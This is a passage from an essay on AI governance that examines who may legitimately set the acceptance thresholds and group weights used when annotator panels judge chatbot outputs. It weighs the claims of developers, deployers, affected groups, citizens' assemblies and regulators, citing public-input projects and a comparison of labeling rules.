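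An objective needed more than 75% support overall and more than 66% support in the segment of the population that liked it least, which is called "bridging support". The segments included age groups, religions and political parties. The published procedure has no step in which participants chose these cutoffs.

The two projects would treat some statements differently. Suppose 80% of the larger Polis group and 70% of the smaller one support a statement. If Konya and colleagues used these two groups, the statement would pass both of their tests, with about 76% support overall and at least 70% in each group. Huang and colleagues would leave it out because its group-aware consensus is 0.56.

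In each area of mental health that Konya and colleagues studied, 96% to 98% of the public supported the final set of objectives. An earlier process produced a mental health policy with 76% support. Konya and colleagues suspect that people agree more easily on objectives because they don't have to agree on what effects a particular rule would have. The two processes differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

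The experts' judgments also determined the weights in the final score for a chatbot's answers. Each rule's weight was proportional to the share of experts who thought it would help achieve the objectives minus the share who thought it would hurt.

### Public input and company decisions since 2025

OpenAI has consulted the public about its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the Spec. OpenAI found that respondents largely agreed with the Spec, and it adopted some changes where they did not. A news summary, LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), reports 80% agreement and participants from more than 50 countries.

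Overall agreement of 80% could mean that everyone disagrees with a fifth of the Spec, or that people in a few countries disagree with most of it. Someone must decide which kind of disagreement calls for a change. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents public input as feedback within the company's process for changing the document, so OpenAI makes that decision with advice from participants.

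In January 2026, Anthropic published a new version of *Claude's Constitution*, which it calls the final authority on its vision for Claude. In the document, the company thanks colleagues and external reviewers for their contributions. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, any other training or instruction given to Claude should be consistent with the constitution.

*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution in training, including to rank responses. It also reports that the document contains hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons. On a panel, a hard constraint would be an acceptance threshold above 1, which no amount of approval could meet. The legal website Lawfare left open whether outside examiners would ever have real authority to amend the constitution.

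Deployers, the organisations that put a model to use, can also set the parameters. In 2022, Gordon and colleagues gave them a tool for this with simulated juries, in which the practitioner chose the groups and set their weights by allocating jury seats. The people whose past labels trained the simulated jurors had no say in how those labels were used.

### How much the rule changes the result

The choice of rule for turning judgments into labels can matter more than what a researcher is trying to measure. *Safety Direction Adapter* tests a patch meant to restore a language model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Three other language models judged the answers, and all three agreed on only 22% of them. The researchers compared five labeling rules and also checked the results of relying on a single judge.

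The table shows how many points the patch added to the average safety score of two families of small models.

| Labelling rule | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the three judges | +8.5 | +3.5 |
| Safe if any judge says so | +26.6 | +23.4 |
| Phrases such as "I cannot", without judges | +1.2 | +3.3 |
| Phrases first, then the majority | +3.7 | +5.0 |
| Phrases first, then any judge | +12.1 | +14.9 |
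| Qwen judge alone | +12.1 | −3.0 |
| Llama judge alone | −0.1 | +2.0 |
| Gemma judge alone | −0.1 | −22.0 |

If the judges have equal weights, the first two rules are thresholds of two-thirds and one-third for calling an answer safe. Lowering the threshold roughly triples the patch's apparent benefit for the Llama models. Giving one judge all the weight can erase the benefit or turn it into a loss. The answers are the same under every rule, although the single-judge rows leave out three of the twelve models.

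The researchers chose the majority rule after seeing these results. They did not choose it to make the patch look better, because any-judge labelling would have shown much larger gains on the small models. But on two larger families, any-judge labelling gave smaller gains than the majority rule. A looser rule also raises the unpatched model's score, so it won't necessarily exaggerate an improvement. Human panels may disagree less than these three judges, but a developer can check this by recalculating its results under several rules.

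A written constitution leaves a similar choice open. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of chatbot answers for which people had already picked the better one. A language model wrote principles to explain the choices, then judged which answer each principle favoured. The researchers took the answer that most principles favoured, and separately asked a language model to read the whole list and pick an answer.

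The majority method and the language model agreed on 73.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. After the researchers refined the principles, agreement rose to 78.4%, though each figure has a margin of error of about four points. The majority method matched the original human choice 60.7% of the time and the language model 64.5%, so neither was clearly the better reading of the principles. Different language models applying the same principles agreed on 73% of votes.

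In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang and colleagues left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve. The public could vote for both honesty and kindness without deciding how a chatbot should answer when the truth would hurt someone.

Repetition can also give a principle extra weight. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's account of an earlier training process, in which the model drew one principle at a time. If every principle is equally likely to be drawn, an idea in two principles has twice the influence of an idea in one. Huang and colleagues merged similar public statements for this reason, whereas Anthropic's earlier constitution used the word "harmless" six times.

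Human annotators fill similar gaps when their instructions conflict. Buyl and colleagues give the example of a tired user who asks a chatbot for health advice. One annotator might favour the most accurate answer, another a referral to a doctor, and a third an answer that calms the user. Buyl and colleagues found that annotators in two datasets of human judgments had excessive discretion and often used it arbitrarily. Annotators therefore influence how much each principle counts, even when a developer believes it has already set the weights.

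### Why an annotator cannot consent for a group

A panel with annotators from many groups cannot consent on behalf of those groups, because people can consent for someone else only if that person has authorised them. A lawyer can accept a settlement because her client hired her and can dismiss her. The developer hires the annotators, and the people they are taken to represent did not choose them and cannot replace them.

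A larger sample gives a better estimate of what a group thinks, but it doesn't supply this authority. Even if a survey showed that 95% of patients would accept an operation, a hospital would still need the next patient's consent.

Members of the same group also disagree with each other. In the exchange about "the lynching tree", 70% of the Black raters called the chatbot's answer unsafe. If that share held for the whole group, one member chosen at random would disagree with the group's majority 30% of the time, and a majority of three random members would do so about 22% of the time. A hundred annotators would nearly eliminate this error, but the 30% who disagreed still would not have consented to the majority's view.

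Annotators have usually agreed only to judge outputs for pay, under a developer's instructions. Someone who approves an answer has not approved a threshold of 0.6, or agreed that the panel should decide what other people may read. Huang and colleagues told participants that their votes would help produce rules for a chatbot, so those participants had a better idea of what they were contributing to. But they could not accept or reject the method of combining the votes.

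For a contractarian, this means that a unanimous vote of annotators on a threshold can bind at most the annotators. Their judgments are still useful evidence of what a group might accept, and Buchanan's test for inherited rules, whether people could expect to do as well in a new negotiation, depends on such evidence. But if a developer wants a group's actual consent, it needs representatives whom the group can appoint and dismiss, such as delegates from a patients' association, though these can speak only for the association's members.

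### What a developer's responsibility justifies

The projects described so far explain their methods in detail but say little about who has a right to choose them. Legal scholarship comes closer to this question. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, who must sometimes decide cases that existing rules don't settle, and asks whose values should guide them. Political theory offers several grounds for a right to decide, including responsibility, consent, stake and mandate, though applying them to panels that judge AI outputs extends the theory.

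Developers can base their claim on responsibility, since they build the model, decide whether to release it and take much of the blame if it hurts someone. It would be unfair to blame a company for an answer that an outside body had forced it to allow. Developers also know which settings their training methods can handle, as Huang and colleagues' choice of cutoff illustrates.

However, responsibility for a harm gives a company a duty to prevent it, not a right to decide how much harm other people must accept. A chemical company is responsible for its waste, but it isn't entitled to decide how polluted a river may be. A developer also profits from releasing its model, so it has a reason to underestimate objections.

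The developer can reply that somebody has to choose the settings before launch and that no other body may be ready to do so. This is a good argument for temporary settings. If the settings expired after a year unless another body renewed them, the developer could launch its model without making its first choice permanent.

Developers could reasonably choose how many annotators judge each output and which statistical method to use for estimating approval rates. They should commit to these choices before seeing the results, and publish what the verdicts would have been under a few alternatives. They could also refuse to release an answer that a panel had approved, but they should explain why, since people who needed the answer won't get it.

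### When users have agreed to a deployer's rules

A deployer's claim rests on the consent of its users, who accept its rules by joining and can leave if they dislike them. Moderators also know what their members find useful. Members of a forum for cancer patients might want blunt answers about survival rates that would upset users of a general chatbot.

This consent is often weak. A pupil cannot easily reject the chatbot her school has chosen, and a person whom a site's users insult or threaten may never have visited it. Few users know which annotators' judgments a filter relies on, so most cannot object to who is on the panel. A deployer could also choose its jurors to get the verdicts it wants.

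Deployers could answer part of this objection by publishing the jury's composition and letting users switch to another filter. They would then have a reasonable claim to set weights and thresholds for outputs that affect only willing users, such as crude jokes in a private group, but not for answers that could help a user injure someone else.

### Giving affected groups a voice without giving them the weights

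People whom an output could harm have a stake in how it is judged, whether or not they use the product. They may also see harms that others miss, a point Huang and colleagues make about people whom AI systems harm disproportionately.

A developer cannot tell from a group's stake who may speak for it, and several groups may each claim to have the most at stake. A group that set its own weight would have no selfish reason to limit itself to a fair share. If the developer chooses the most agreeable spokesperson, it gains power over the group it claims to have consulted.

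Affected groups can reply that being heard requires less proof than having a veto. A disability organisation can show that a chatbot's advice about wheelchairs is dangerous without representing every disabled person. Such organisations could nominate annotators, propose ways of dividing people into groups, and supply evidence of how much an unwanted acceptance would hurt their members. That evidence should affect the objection ratio, λ, and the weights, but another body should decide by how much.

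### Assemblies chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly could take on that task. Organisers choose ordinary people by lot, give them time to hear evidence and ask them for a joint recommendation. Everyone eligible has the same chance of being chosen, and members don't face re-election. Bachmann and colleagues' deliberative council would have a similar role in weighting stakeholder groups.

People who are not chosen for an assembly never authorise its members to act for them, a weakness it shares with a panel of annotators. Whoever convenes the assembly can also influence the result by choosing the experts, the questions and the population its members come from. An American assembly would have little claim to decide for users in India.

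A legislature can give the assembly part of the authority it lacks by creating it in law and keeping the power to overrule it. Voters can then remove the legislators who gave the assembly its powers, a control they lack over a developer that runs a survey. An assembly without this mandate can still advise, and a developer that rejects its advice can publish the reasons.

An assembly is best suited to choosing λ and the group weights, because both require value judgments. Konya and colleagues reported high support for objectives, which suggests that members might agree more easily if they discussed what the weights should achieve before choosing numbers. They could ask, for example, whether a small group that suffers most of the harm should be able to stop an output. Technical staff could then calculate which weights and thresholds would put the members' answer into effect.

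### Regulators and the limits of a legal mandate

Regulators get their mandate from legislation, which can let them fine a company that ignores its own threshold. Without such enforcement, a developer can override an agreement with its panel. A regulator can also protect people who never consented to a chatbot's rules and impose the same minimum standard on competing companies, so that none gains customers by lowering its threshold.

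But legislators rarely say how many objections should block an answer, so a regulator that chooses the number uses its own judgment. Caputo asks how to keep powerful decision-makers consistent with democracy in situations that lawmakers did not foresee. This discretion is most dangerous for political speech, because a government agency that set the group weights for jokes about the government could give more weight to the people least likely to find them funny.

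Courts deal with similar gaps by publishing their reasons, following earlier decisions and allowing appeals, and a regulator can do the same. Buyl and colleagues point out that legal precedents develop gradually, which leaves time for review and correction, whereas a model can repeat an annotator's judgment across millions of conversations almost immediately. A regulator would therefore need to review a threshold soon after launch and be able to suspend it during an appeal.

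These limits suggest a narrow role for regulators. They could set minimum thresholds for severe physical harms, require developers to disclose all their settings, and check how developers recruit annotators. They should leave the weights for political and religious speech to bodies that the government does not control.

### When several bodies share the decision

Suppose an assembly concludes that, for answers about dangerous chemicals, an unwanted acceptance is three times as bad as an unwanted rejection, which gives a threshold of 0.75. The regulator considers it four times as bad and requires 0.8, and a school that deploys the model wants 0.9. If each body may raise the threshold but none may lower it, the panel has to use 0.9.

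Each body can then block an output, so the problem of unanimity returns among the bodies that set the rule. The regulator could avoid this by also setting an upper limit. If the threshold had to fall between 0.8 and 0.85, a school could choose its own but could not withhold from pupils every answer that a few annotators disliked.

Even then, a developer could avoid the stricter threshold by classifying a question about mixing cleaning products as household advice. A regulator that sets the threshold for dangerous chemicals would therefore also have to inspect a random sample of the developer's classifications.
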